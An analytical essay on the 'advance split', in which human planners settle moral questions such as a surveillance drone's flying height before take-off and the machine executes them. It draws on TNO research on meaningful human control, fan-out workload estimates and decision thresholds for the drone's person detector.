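# Dividing a mission between humans who make the moral decisions in advance and machines that carry out the rest

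## Background: moral decisions and the division of work between people and machines

Before a surveillance drone takes off, a mission planner forbids it to fly low over civilians. The drone then flies the mission without a pilot and follows that rule.

The planner and the drone form a human-machine team, which is one or more people and one or more machines that work toward a shared goal over a period of time. The human handles the morally sensitive part of the job during preparation, and the machine does the rest alone. This arrangement, the *advance split*, is one of several ways to leave moral questions to people when machines do much of the work. Its main alternative is the *takeover pattern*, in which the machine works while a human watches and steps in when a moral decision comes up. Both come from research on military teams, much of it at the Dutch research organization TNO, whose researchers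 expect the ideas to apply also to health care and cars.

### Why let a machine act alone

The split is needed only when a pilot cannot steer the drone by radio throughout the mission. The armed drones that the United States flew after the attacks of September 11, 2001 did not need it. They did nothing without an operator's instruction, and a human decided on every weapon release. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) gives three reasons why armed forces want machines that can do more on their own. The radio link may fail because the machine is indoors or in a tunnel, or because an enemy is jamming the signal. Events may move too fast for a remote operator, as in cyber operations or defense against hypersonic missiles. There may also be too many machines for each to have an operator, as in a swarm.

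This shows that a person often cannot be there to settle moral questions when they come up, but not that a machine would settle them well.

### Who does what better

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before anyone asked which parts of it were moral. They call this function allocation, and its founding text is *Human engineering for an effective air-navigation and traffic-control system* (1951), a report that the psychologist Paul Fitts edited and wrote with nine others. The group judged that people were better than the machines of the day at six things: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. They judged machines better at five: responding quickly and applying force smoothly and precisely; doing repetitive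 routine work; holding information briefly and then erasing it completely; reasoning deductively, including calculating; and doing many things at once. Someone who takes the list literally will automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to the operator.

The Fitts list has become dated. In *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, De Winter and Dodou (2011) defend it as a simple theory of what people end up automating, but they concede that computers had already passed humans at chess and, under certain circumstances, at recognizing faces. They also quote Fitts, who later, in 1962, called the list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

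Dekker and Woods (2002), in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra?*, raised a deeper objection to lists like Fitts's. (MABA-MABA stands for "men are better at, machines are better at", the nickname for such lists.) They argued that automation transforms the human work that remains, and that people have to adapt their skills and routines to it. In their view, the lists wrongly assume that a designer can replace a person with a machine and leave everything around it unchanged. Dekker and Woods proposed asking how to make people and machines work together instead of who does what. Two decades earlier, Bainbridge (1983) had argued in *Ironies of Automation* that automating an industrial process may expand the problems with the human operator instead of removing them.

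De Winter and Dodou reply that advice about good teamwork doesn't explicitly tell a designer whether to automate a particular function. They also point out that Fitts's group, in the 1951 report, urged "great caution" in assuming that people can monitor complex automatic machines and take over when these break down, and warned that a pilot who relies too much on the autopilot may lose manual skill. Both replies seem fair, though the second somewhat concedes the point, because if Fitts's group foresaw these problems, they knew that the list alone could not settle how to divide the work.

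The objection applies to the advance split because, once the drone does the flying, the human's remaining job is to plan for situations they may never see. This is a different job from piloting with the routine parts taken out. It requires *anticipatory awareness*, the ability to foresee the morally relevant situations that a machine may meet later, and there is no particular reason to expect a good pilot to have it.

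Dividing work by moral sensitivity also uses a different test from Fitts's list, which assigns each task to whoever performs it better. The moral division depends at least partly on who should be accountable for the result. Van Diggelen and colleagues also appeal to competence, arguing that machines lack the evolutionary background and the capability to appreciate the emotional impact of a decision. But if competence were the only reason for the division, the human share would shrink as machines improved, as the human column of Fitts's list has. Improvements in machines do less to weaken an argument based on accountability.

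*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) draws on later work on function allocation to distinguish who does which work, how far each function is automated, and how much control people have. One of the works it builds on, by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, argues that a high level of automation can coexist with a high level of human control. Dividing a mission between humans who make the moral decisions in advance and machines that carry out the rest depends on this being true.

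### What counts as a moral decision

Van Diggelen and colleagues define a moral decision as a decision that affects human values, such as physical integrity, privacy, safety or freedom. The values may be the decision maker's own or somebody else's. The effect can come later in a chain of decisions, so the definition covers software that sorts contacts into friendly and hostile, because a commander may later open fire based on its labels. Decisions not to act also count, as do decisions to delegate, so a planner who sends a drone out alone has already made a moral decision, whatever rules the drone is given.

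A *morally sensitive task* is a part of the work that requires moral decisions. The rest of the work is non-moral, and the usual example is locomotion.

Three years earlier, van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2020), a partly overlapping group, drew the line between moral and other decisions differently in *Allocation of Moral Decision-Making in Human-Agent Teams*. They defined moral decision-making as making decisions with a moral dimension, meaning right, wrong or something in between. They considered a situation morally sensitive only if its moral dimensions were important enough to warrant more involved deliberation than an ordinary decision. They also used the example of a surveillance drone, which searches an area for a person, profiles that person by appearance and movement, and may issue a warning. Moral decisions arise only in the profiling and the warning. The drone can do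 the rest largely by itself, which by implication includes choosing how high to fly.

The 2023 chapter treats the height of flight over civilians as a moral decision, because flying low allows a thorough inspection but intrudes on people's privacy. Humans therefore make a decision that was previously assigned to the machine, even though the maneuver is the same.

The 2020 wording does not strictly require the earlier answer. Someone who thinks it wrong to hover over a family's garden could call flying height a moral matter under either definition. The broad definition just makes that conclusion much harder to avoid. It also has no threshold, which looks like a weakness. A robot's path through a crowd affects people's safety, so even locomotion, the standard example of a non-moral task, sometimes affects human values. In practice, somebody has to make a moral decision about which effects are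 large enough to count before the work can be divided.

### Meaningful human control

The requirement that people make the moral decisions is called *meaningful human control*. It means that people have enough time, information and understanding to make these decisions, and can answer for them. The phrase comes from the dispute over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has launched them. An early source is *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper by the British non-governmental organization Article 36. The paper responded to a 2011 note in which the UK Ministry of Defence wrote that moving from a drone that reports targets to a supervisor to one that fires based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step". The ministry thought a drone of the second kind could be entirely legal, provided the system properly assessed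 the principles of humanitarian law.

Article 36 wanted human control over each individual attack and named three requirements. The operator and the planners need adequate information about the target area, the reasons for suggesting a target, and the likely effects. A human operator must start the attack by a positive action. The people who assess the information and execute the attack must be accountable for the consequences. The organization wrote that nobody envisages an autonomous weapon without a human who sets some parameters of its mission, but that this alone "is clearly not sufficient human control". Its argument concerns attacks, where a mistake can kill, and does not automatically apply to decisions such as how high a camera drone flies, but anyone who wants to base control entirely on prior instructions has to answer it.

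The phrase "meaningful human control" spread without an agreed meaning. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear whether they meant control over the weapon, its critical functions or each attack. Calvert (2025) reports in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control* that the concept has since spread to automated driving and health care. There is a consensus that autonomous systems should be under meaningful human control, but no generally accepted way to put it into practice.

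Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) give the best-known philosophical account in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They note that a person "in the loop" may control nothing that matters, for instance if the whole job is to press a button when a light comes on. They propose two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, which they call tracking and tracing.

*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts in its surroundings that bear on those reasons. A system meets this condition if it would have behaved differently, and in the right way, had the reasons or the facts been different. One example of failure is an image classifier trained to tell wolves from huskies. It gave the right answers, but it relied on the background, because most of the wolf photographs had snow in them, and so it would have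 labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

*Tracing* means that the system's actions lead back to at least one person, among those who design or use it, who is in a position to understand both what the system can do in the world and that others may legitimately hold him or her to account for its effects. The idea is modelled on the drunk driver, who is in no state to choose well at the moment of the crash but who chose earlier to drink, knowing that a drive would follow. If the programmers know the machine's limits but regard its use as the commander's business, while the commander accepts responsibility but overrates the machine, nobody has both kinds of understanding, and there is a gap in responsibility even though everyone meant well.

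Neither condition requires the human to be close to the action in space or time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven differ here from critics of autonomous weapons such as Peter Asaro, who insists on a human decision close to the time of each attack. They also think it is not enough for commanders to follow NATO's existing targeting procedures, since a commander can comply with a procedure and still misjudge the machine. They do not think that control makes an operation good, since a commander who knowingly uses a crude weapon for an unlawful attack satisfies both conditions.

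When humans make the moral decisions in advance, tracing is probably the easier condition to meet, because an identifiable person wrote the rule and can, with suitable training, know what the machine will do with it. Tracking is harder, because a machine following a fixed rule responds to the rule author's reasons only in the kinds of situation the author had in mind. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021), in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams*, nonetheless accept that a machine can act alone and remain under meaningful human control. They ask that its behavior match human values and ethical guidelines and that the people involved feel in control, for example because they instructed the machine beforehand and then see that it complies.

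Van Diggelen and colleagues turn the requirement into a rule for dividing work. Humans make all the moral decisions, but machines may *carry out* moral decisions that humans have already made. A guided torpedo clearly fits the rule, because people made the decision when it left the ship. A naval mine that explodes when it recognizes a certain acoustic signature is less clear, since its users have described a kind of target without picking one. An unmanned vessel that neutralizes whatever it classifies as a threat has even more freedom to interpret its orders. The TNO group acknowledge that they cannot define how much freedom is too much and that experts have to judge it. This is awkward because the advance split depends on the distinction between making a decision and carrying it out.

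### Team design patterns, prior control and real-time control

To compare ways of dividing the work, these researchers use *team design patterns*, reusable descriptions of who does which task, and when, in a team of humans and machines. The patterns include drawings in which figures of people and machines lift blocks that stand for tasks, red for moral ones and blue for ordinary ones, with arrows leading from one phase of the work to the next. Van der Waa and colleagues (2020) pair each drawing with a list of requirements, advantages and disadvantages, so that people from different disciplines can argue about the same proposal.

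The entry for the takeover pattern requires the human to see a morally sensitive decision coming in time and understand what is at stake, and the machine to be able to halt and resume at any moment. The listed advantages are that the human carries full responsibility and the machine needs no moral competence. The disadvantages are that a person with too much to watch loses track, and a person with too little to do gets drowsy or distracted. Either way, the machine ends up making moral decisions because nobody stepped in. Fitts had earlier raised the same concern about people monitoring machines for breakdowns.

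The human may also become a scapegoat. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that unexpectedly hands full control to its driver in a difficult traffic situation. The driver is then in a *moral crumple zone*, a role in which a person takes the blame for a failure they had no real means to prevent.

Patterns are abstract, and adopting one is not enough to give a team meaningful human control, because the team or its organization still has to create the conditions for it. Van der Waa and colleagues add that a pattern can become so generic that it no longer relates to any real problem, and that the number of possible combinations could grow very quickly. They offered their four patterns as proposals and left the evaluation to later research.

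The two arrangements differ most in timing. The takeover pattern relies on *real-time control*, which people exercise when the moral problem arises or shortly before, while the advance split relies on *prior control*, which they exercise earlier. Van Diggelen and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between information and time. In real time, people can have all the facts of the situation if these are communicated well enough, but they may not have time to think them through. Beforehand, they have time to deliberate, but the earlier they decide, the less accurate their picture of the situation is. Real-time control requires *situation awareness*, an accurate understanding of what is happening now around and inside the system, and good displays can help with that. Prior control requires a sufficiently accurate prediction of the moral circumstances, and a display of the present situation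 helps only to the extent that the future resembles it.

They advise making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for last-minute adjustments to the plan. This is sensible where it is feasible, but the conditions that make autonomous machines desirable also hinder real-time control. A machine that has lost its radio link cannot receive an adjustment, and in a fast enough engagement there is no time to send one. According to the 2020 paper, an operator watching many drones no longer understands any single situation well enough to know that an adjustment is needed. Under those conditions, humans have to rely mainly on prior control.

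## The surveillance drone that may not fly low over civilians

The 2023 chapter by van Diggelen and colleagues states the rule against flying low over civilians in one sentence. The chapter also describes a general method for analyzing a mission's moral risks, but doesn't apply it to the drone. Applying it shows how many decisions a short rule can contain.

### From a list of tasks to a flight rule

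The planners start by listing the mission's tasks. A surveillance drone takes off, flies to an area, follows a path at a certain height, points its camera, records, and comes home. For each task, the planners ask who decides, when, with what information, and under how much time pressure. They also write scenarios, including what-if scenarios in which something goes wrong, because the task list covers only a mission that goes as planned.

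The next step is to find conflicts between values. Planners list the values at stake, such as safety and privacy, and go through the scenarios to find moments when the team can serve one value only by sacrificing another. Most of the drone's tasks raise little conflict, but choosing its height does, because flying lower allows a more thorough inspection and intrudes more on privacy. Van Diggelen and colleagues want soldiers, ethicists and representatives of civilians to do this analysis together, immersed in the scenario through a detailed walkthrough or virtual reality so that they appreciate the conflict. Including civilians would be difficult for a covert flight, since planners can hardly consult the village they are about to watch.

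The severity of the conflict depends on the camera. With a fixed lens, a picture taken from 100 m covers about 11 times as much ground as one taken from 30 m, but a person fills only about one eleventh as many pixels. If each pixel covers a width of 1 cm on the ground from 30 m, it covers 3.3 cm from 100 m. A walking stick or rifle barrel 3 cm thick is therefore three pixels wide from 30 m but less than one pixel wide from 100 m, where an analyst may no longer be able to tell whether a man is armed.

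The detail that the analyst loses is largely the same detail that intrudes on people, so no height is good for both with this camera. With a zoom lens, however, a drone could obey the rule by staying at 100 m and still film every courtyard in close-up. The rule would then do very little for privacy, though it would still spare people some of the noise and menace of a drone overhead. Planners therefore need to record the rule's purpose as well as the height. Otherwise, someone who later fits a different camera may defeat that purpose without noticing.

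Then people decide which value to compromise, and their choice may depend on their ethical theory. A utilitarian planner adds up the expected benefits and harms of flying low, including the harm to the villagers' goodwill, and would probably want the height to vary with the stakes. A deontologist starts from duties and rights and is more comfortable with a flat prohibition, because a right is supposed to hold even when violating it would be useful. Relational ethics is about how people relate to one another, here the troops and the villagers, so a detour around a ceremony may matter more than 70 m of height. Virtue ethics is about what a person of good character and practical wisdom would do, so it mostly concerns the planners and how they learn from one mission to the next. A prohibition issued before take-off fits deontology best and relational ethics worst, since it is hard to know in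 advance where people will be and what terms they will be on with the troops.

The decision then has to be turned into rules that a drone can follow, which means defining "low", "over" and "civilian". A camera can at best detect a person, whereas being a civilian is a legal status, so a workable rule probably has to cover everyone the drone detects. Detectors make mistakes, and even a perfect one might not give the drone enough time to climb. A drone that climbs at 3 m per second needs 23 seconds to get from 30 m to 100 m, and if it keeps moving forward at 10 m per second, it covers another 230 m in that time. By the time it reaches the permitted height, it may already have filmed the people from close by. The planner could have it approach at 100 m and descend only where it has detected nobody, or could mark the village on a map and keep the drone high everywhere within it. The second option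 needs no detector, but the drone can't inspect any of the village closely, including the empty parts.

Somebody also has to decide what the drone should do when this rule conflicts with another. For example, a drone with a failing battery has to land, but the nearest field may have people in it.

After that, nobody weighs privacy against thoroughness again until the drone lands. In *Crisis Governance at the Joints*, Longo (2026) endorses much the same division of labor for drone swarms in disaster response. Longo holds that teams have to distinguish moral tasks for humans from technical tasks for machines. On this view, meaningful human control doesn't require a person to direct every drone movement, but it does require people and institutions to control the mission's purpose, its operating boundaries and its morally significant classifications. It also requires escalation, review, accountability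 and, where feasible, intervention. The height rule meets one of these requirements by setting an operating boundary. But the drone still classifies shapes on the ground as people during flight, and that classification is morally significant.

### Other ways to divide the same flight

The 2023 chapter sets the advance split beside several alternatives, which make quite different demands on the people and on the machine.

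| Arrangement | What people have to do | What the machine has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Advance split | Foresee the morally relevant situations and settle them before take-off | Follow the rule and detect when it applies |
| Takeover by a watching human | Follow the flight, see a moral decision coming and make it in time | Halt or hand over at any moment |
| Several people deciding in advance | Pass instructions down a chain and keep them consistent | Follow the combined instructions |
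| Advance decision plus a last-moment human decision | Prepare the decision, then confirm or change it in light of current information | Follow the plan, report the situation and wait for an answer |
| A machine that flags moral sensitivity | Stay available, catch up quickly and decide | Recognize a morally sensitive situation, explain it and hand over |

In the takeover version of the drone example, the operation plan has the drone flying low from the start. When the operator notices that it is observing civilians, he or she either keeps it low to inspect thoroughly or sends it higher to protect privacy. The operator can therefore favor inspection at one courtyard and privacy at the next. The advance split replaces dozens of these decisions with one made beforehand, so the team can no longer treat cases differently. This has some benefit, because an operator in the sixth hour of a shift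 may treat cases differently for no good reason.

Having several people decide in advance reflects how armed forces already work. A commander plans the mission, a briefing officer briefs it and soldiers execute it, and each can use newer information to refine or redirect an earlier command. A legal adviser might set a minimum height for the whole operation, the local commander might add the market square, and the soldier who launches the drone might add a street where a crowd has just gathered. This option is underrated because it brings late information into the rule without a radio link during the flight. However, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) point out in *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence* that the more numerous and diverse the people in control are, the harder it becomes to designate someone as responsible.

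When a human also decides at the last moment, the drone might have standing permission to inspect certain courtyards but still need approval before each descent. The human can take the actual circumstances into account, but has to both plan and watch. The 2023 chapter adds that this arrangement may protect drone pilots who suffer emotionally from killing people at long range. That seems doubtful in general. In a review of research on remote operators, Longo reports that physical distance doesn't reliably create moral distance, that sensor displays can make operators feel closer to the people they watch, and that jammed sensors or missing information can leave them powerless when they most need to act. A last-moment decision over a poor connection would put an operator in that position.

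The machine that flags moral sensitivity lets the human do unrelated work until it raises a flag. Researchers have since tried this arrangement with firefighting robots. In van der Waa and colleagues' version, the machine detects the situation, hands over the work, explains the moral context and supports the human in deciding. They warn that the handover may take too long and that the explanation may bias the human. The machine also needs some moral competence, which the advance split is supposed to make unnecessary. The drone in the advance split only has to recognize people on the ground, which is a much narrower job than recognizing that a situation is morally sensitive.

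Only the advance split and the chain of planners work without a radio link. The 2023 chapter gave reasons for doing without a link, and the 2025 paper adds that a mission may require radio silence because transmissions can reveal the drone to the enemy. It also advises against moving away from direct control without a compelling reason, and treats unpredictability and high risk as reasons to stay close to it. By that advice, a single drone with a good connection and an attentive operator shouldn't use the advance split.

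Experts also differ on what the choice should depend on. For *Capturing the design space of meaningful human control in military systems*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Vince (2025) interviewed twelve people from fields such as engineering, philosophy and the military. They found both consensus and variation in how the interviewees understood meaningful human control. Moral sensitivity and destructiveness emerged as separate considerations. The camera drone shows why they should be separate, because it destroys nothing but still raises a moral question every time it flies over a garden.

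### What the rule saves in operator time

Under the takeover pattern, even a few drones can need more than one operator. Suppose, using invented figures, that each drone comes across people 12 times an hour and that an operator needs 90 seconds each time to look at the picture, think and choose a height. One drone then takes up 18 minutes of the operator's time per hour. Four drones take up 72 minutes, so one operator could not handle them all.

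Researchers who study the control of several vehicles by one person use a formula for this. *Fan-out* (FO), the number of vehicles that one operator can handle, is given in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008) as

FO = NT / IT + 1

where IT is the interaction time, which the operator spends on a vehicle each time it needs attention, and NT is the neglect time, during which the vehicle then performs acceptably without any. In the example, a drone comes across people every 300 seconds on average and needs attention for 90 of them. IT is therefore 90 and NT is 210, which gives a fan-out of 3.3.

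That is still too generous, because it assumes that the encounters come one at a time. If they come at random moments, the usual queueing formula for a fixed handling time gives an average wait of about 68 seconds with two drones and nearly seven minutes with three. By then, a moving drone would have flown over the people at whatever height it happened to be and left them far behind. The drone's default height would therefore settle most cases, even though the operator would officially be in control.

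Such low numbers are compatible with field evidence on larger swarms. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied exercises at US Army urban training sites, part of a program run by the military research agency DARPA. According to Mobility Engineering Technology's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, the swarm commanders' estimated workload often crossed the overload threshold, but only for a few minutes at a time, and they completed the missions. One person can supervise 100 robots if each needs no more than 36 seconds of attention an hour, whereas the drones in the example need 18 minutes each. A few minutes of overload also matter more when the work consists of moral decisions. A hundred drones with 12 encounters an hour would have 60 encounters in three minutes, and the operator couldn't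 go back afterward to decide any that were missed.

Now suppose the team uses the advance split and writes the rule once, in 40 minutes. With four drones in the air, the takeover pattern would use up that much operator time in 33 minutes, so within the first hour the rule saves more time than it took to write.

The planner won't have foreseen some encounters. If one in 12 is unforeseen, four drones together have four such encounters an hour, or 12 in a three-hour mission. While the radio works, a person can decide an hour's worth in six minutes, compared with 72 minutes for every encounter, provided that 90 seconds each is still enough for someone who hasn't been following the flight. When the radio doesn't work, nobody decides these cases, and the drone applies a rule written for a different situation or falls back on a default. If another 40 minutes of planning halved the unforeseen share,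 two cases an hour would remain.

If each encounter takes 60 seconds, one operator could in theory just about manage five drones. The exact number at which takeover fails isn't important, because across a wide range of figures the rule saves most of the work and leaves only the cases the planner never thought about.

### Deciding early means knowing less

Planners could reduce the number of such cases by writing the rule closer to the flight, but they would have less time to deliberate. A month before the flight, they have time to consult lawyers and argue about privacy, but they don't know who will be in the village that day. They may have fresh images an hour before, but little time to consult anyone.

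Advance care directives, which emerged in medicine in the 1970s, let patients make decisions about treatment for a time when they will no longer be able to. In *Meaningful human command*, Devitt (2023) proposes an equivalent for autonomous weapons and other military machines, an "advance control directive" that commanders would draw up before deployment. But Devitt reports that while the medical directives have been somewhat useful, for instance with dementia patients, there is much evidence that they are not linked to the outcomes that matter. Decisions near the end of life change rapidly with the patient's condition, and it is extremely hard to discuss the possibilities in enough depth beforehand.

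Devitt replies that people can limit a machine in ways that they cannot limit an illness. They may be able to find some functions for which planning works, and the machine won't change its mind about the agreement. The first point is strong, because a planner can confine a drone to a small area for half an hour. The second also has a drawback, because nobody can notice that the instructions don't fit when a drone is out of radio contact, as relatives and doctors can at a patient's bedside.

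In the medical comparison, an advance directive carries more legal weight if the patient was well informed and had sustained conversations with experts than if there was only a single chat. Devitt argues by analogy that a commander who received only partial information isn't in a position to take moral responsibility for what follows. Commanders would also need skills such as reasoning about complex hypothetical situations and probabilities, and knowing how the machine behaves and when it halts. Devitt suggests building these skills in simulations that run at a human pace, with fast machines slowed down and slow ones sped up. For a surveillance drone, this could mean compressing a six-hour flight into the few minutes in which something happens.

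Planners need anticipatory awareness, which in the 2025 paper covers the machine's own behavior as well as its surroundings. Ordinary situation awareness includes projection, as when an operator extrapolates a car's path from what is visible now. Anticipatory awareness goes further, because planners have to imagine scenarios with no direct connection to the present.

In the paper's main example, a person at a base sends a drone to photograph a village from low altitude, along a route that avoids the sacred buildings. The person makes the moral decision before the flight. If the drone encounters what the person expected, the person exercised meaningful human control over it. If it comes across a funeral procession for which it has no instructions, that suggests an error in the person's anticipatory awareness, and they may have lost control.

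This account makes control depend on luck. If two planners prepared with equal care and only one of their drones came across a funeral, that planner would have lost control and the other would have kept it. This makes the standard awkward for commanders, who would want to apply it before take-off to decide whether the mission may go ahead. A more usable test would be whether the planner foresaw what a careful person could have foreseen, which is close to Devitt's condition that people are responsible only for consequences they can reasonably foresee. The planner in the example does poorly on that test too, because every village has funerals, and someone who knew that the sacred buildings mattered could have considered what happens in and around them.

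The wording of the rule also matters. A route that avoids sacred buildings doesn't protect the mourners in the street, but a rule against flying low over civilians would have covered them even if nobody had thought of funerals. A rule about people is therefore more robust to surprises than one about buildings. However, it requires the drone to detect people, whereas buildings stay where the map shows them. It is also incomplete, because a drone circling at 100 m can still spoil a funeral.

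Planners can also shorten the period they have to predict. The Harpy, a weapon that searches for enemy radars on its own, is limited to two hours of searching partly for this reason. In a sufficiently unpredictable place, even two hours may be too long, and the 2025 paper concludes that anticipatory awareness is then close to impossible.

### Prescribing actions and setting goals

One way to handle unpredictability is to tell the machine what to achieve and let it choose how. Van Diggelen and colleagues distinguish action-based prior control, in which the human prescribes what the machine does, from goal-based prior control, in which the human sets a goal and the machine chooses actions that lead to it. Their example of goal-based control is a navigation system, which plans a route to the destination the driver enters. The results don't radically surprise the driver, who knows that the roads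 lead there and that the system obeys basic traffic rules.

Goal-based control therefore requires anticipatory awareness plus what the paper calls system understanding. The human must be able to predict how the machine will turn the goal into actions in each situation that may come up. This takes a grasp of the system's behavior but no expertise in neural networks. Even that can be unattainable, as with the fictional microdrones in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, which use uploaded photographs to hunt people. Their operator would have to know what a drone would do if it encountered a lookalike or found its target among bystanders, and the authors doubt that anyone could.

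They describe actions and goals as the ends of a continuum, and it is possible to write instructions for the surveillance drone at several points along it:

- Fly this route, at 100 m over the village and at 30 m elsewhere.
- Stay at 100 m or higher within 50 m of any person.
- Photograph every roof in the village and disturb the residents as little as possible.

The fixed route is the easiest to predict, but also the most easily made unsuitable by unforeseen events. Under the instruction about roofs, the drone could adapt to a funeral if it had some way to recognize that a procession can be disturbed. But it would then be weighing roof inspection against disturbance, a conflict that humans were supposed to settle. The 2023 chapter defines keeping machines out of moral decisions as excluding any autonomous behavior that influences the outcome of such a decision. It is hard to see how the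 instruction about roofs could meet that definition, although the 2025 paper accepts goal-based control as a possible form of meaningful human control. The best way to reconcile the two is probably to allow goals only where the choices left to the machine don't affect anyone much. The 50 m rule roughly does this by fixing the balance between inspection and privacy and leaving the path to the drone, which may be why it works so well as an example.

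Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) make a bolder proposal in *Meaningful Human Command*. They consider "control" the wrong ideal for machines with real autonomy, because it assumes that a human micromanages them. They would replace it with command as Western armies understand it, in which a commander states the purpose, the limits and the desired result, and lets subordinates work out how to achieve it.

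They illustrate this with a fictional story about a driverless vehicle that carries an unconscious soldier to surgery. The commander chooses one of three routes and tells the vehicle to put concealment before speed. The vehicle must report back if its exposure to detection rises above nominal limits, and it must notify the commander, with a recommendation, if a deviation adds more than 5% to the travel time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle sends a message that doesn't get through, then takes the detour without an answer.

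Hepworth and colleagues present this as the vehicle showing initiative within its commander's intent, and the detour does look sensible. But the order relied on the duty to report to keep the commander involved in hard cases, and that failed at the first spot without radio coverage. The order didn't cover what the vehicle should do if nobody answered. That is the first what-if scenario to write for any machine that people send out because the link may fail.

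The surveillance drone's instructions are easy to fix. The planner can add that if the drone finds something its instructions don't cover and can't reach anyone, it should climb and leave. This default would sacrifice some intelligence but avoid most of the harm that a camera drone could do by staying. It wouldn't avoid the harm that comes from doing nothing. Devitt describes an autonomous vessel that could help a nearby stranded ship but would reveal its position by doing so. Under a standing order to withdraw, the vessel would leave, even if the person who wrote the order had never considered such a case.

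### Eight soldiers and a robot dog

The 2023 chapter also reports a small user study, part of a project for the Dutch Ministry of Defence. Van Diggelen and colleagues invited eight soldiers to a laboratory to walk on a treadmill through a virtual town in a fictional country. An explosion had hit a block of flats, and nobody knew whether it was an accident or an attack. One team of three soldiers and five dog-shaped robots searched for victims while another covertly gathered intelligence on possible perpetrators. The robots were unarmed and had the abilities that the researchers expected robots to have about eight years later. The situations of interest included a robot out of sight, a house search, the triage of victims and a lost network connection.

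Some of the soldiers said that meaningful human control was important but shouldn't increase their workload, for example by making them approve many of the robot's activities. The researchers then added a requirement to limit communication, and suggested putting more effort into prior control as one way to do this. Participants also said that not knowing what a robot was doing out of sight made them feel less in control.

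A week later the soldiers returned for a workshop on values, in which the researchers led them through the scenario again and mapped what they cared about. The soldiers weighed the safety of civilians against the safety of their own troops, and good relations with the population against privacy. One said that troops who wanted to avoid all risk to themselves might as well have stayed at home, and another would always put care before speed. Planners could turn a firm preference like that into a rule, but they would first have to find out whether the other soldiers and the people in the block of flats agree with it.

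The participants also pointed out that missions seldom go entirely to plan. They asked for what-if instructions, which describe likely deviations in detail and specify how the robot should act in each.

None of this tested dividing the mission in advance. The researchers deliberately did not commit the teams to a design pattern in this first round, so no group worked under rules set beforehand while another worked by takeover, and the chapter reports no comparison of the resulting decisions. With eight participants and an imagined robot, the study provides some evidence that constant approvals annoy soldiers, but hardly any that instructions given beforehand would serve them better.

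The soldiers' two complaints are also in tension, because they wanted to approve less but know more about what the robot was doing. Prior instructions reduce the approvals, but they don't help the soldiers know what an out-of-sight robot is doing, and a robot that has lost its connection can't report at all. The what-if instructions add another difficulty. The researchers concluded that the robot would have to determine for itself when to carry out each one, so it would have to establish that its situation is the one the planner had in mind. The surveillance drone would first have to determine whether there is a person in the picture.

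## The drone's person detector: moral choices left in the machine's part

Dividing the mission in advance assumes that the machine's part contains no moral decisions. But the drone has to determine whether anyone is below, and its camera images often leave that uncertain. A dark shape beside a wall may be a woman sitting in the shade or a pile of sacks. The drone has to stay low or climb, and either could be a mistake.

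### How sure the drone has to be

Let A be the harm of flying low over a person, and B the cost of climbing when nobody is there, which includes time, battery and the lost close view of the wall. If p is the probability that someone is there, flying low has an expected loss of p·A and climbing has an expected loss of (1 − p)·B. The drone should climb when

p·A > (1 − p)·B

which rearranges to

p > B / (A + B)

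Only the ratio of A to B matters, so the planners don't need a unit for measuring intrusion. If they consider an intrusion nine times as bad as a needless climb, the threshold is 1/(9 + 1), or 0.1. Suppose the dark shape has a 0.3 probability of being a person. If a needless climb counts as a loss of 1, flying low has an expected loss of 0.3 × 9 = 2.7, and climbing has an expected loss of 0.7 × 1 = 0.7. The drone should therefore climb, even though the shape is probably a pile of sacks.

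Software that simply picks the more probable answer has a threshold of 0.5, and with that setting the drone would stay low. This is correct only if A equals B. An engineer who leaves the default in place has made a stranger's privacy worth one needless climb, probably without thinking about strangers at all. The formula also works backward, because any threshold t implies that A is (1 − t)/t times B:

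| Threshold | Needless climbs that one intrusion is worth | What the drone does at p = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Stays low |
| 0.25 | 3 | Climbs |
| 0.1 | 9 | Climbs |
| 0.01 | 99 | Climbs |

Planners who would struggle to pick a probability can probably say how many needless climbs they would accept to avoid one intrusion. Representatives of the villagers could answer that question too.

The derivation counts no loss when the drone climbs away from a real person, although the drone loses its close view then too. Planners can allow for this by defining A as the harm of the intrusion minus the value of the view. If the value of the view exceeds the harm, A is negative and the drone should never climb, but planners who believe that have no reason to forbid low flight over civilians.

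The drone may also have a third option, such as keeping its distance and looking again with a heat sensor. If a second look counts as a loss of 0.2 on the same scale and settles whether a person is there, it is better than flying low or climbing at any probability between about 0.02 and 0.8. The people who choose the drone's other options may therefore affect the villagers as much as whoever sets the threshold.

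### Inductive risk

Scientists face the same problem when they decide whether their evidence is good enough, and philosophers call it *inductive risk*. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this problem makes value judgments part of science. No evidence completely verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how serious a mistake would be. A scientist testing whether a drug contains a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient has to be surer than someone checking a batch of belt buckles.

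Rudner quoted a statistics textbook that admitted the usual significance levels, such as 5%, had become established without any rigid theoretical justification. He also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had needed to be that the first atomic explosion would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever consciously considered the question in that form. People may likewise use a detector's default threshold of 0.5 without asking what it implies.

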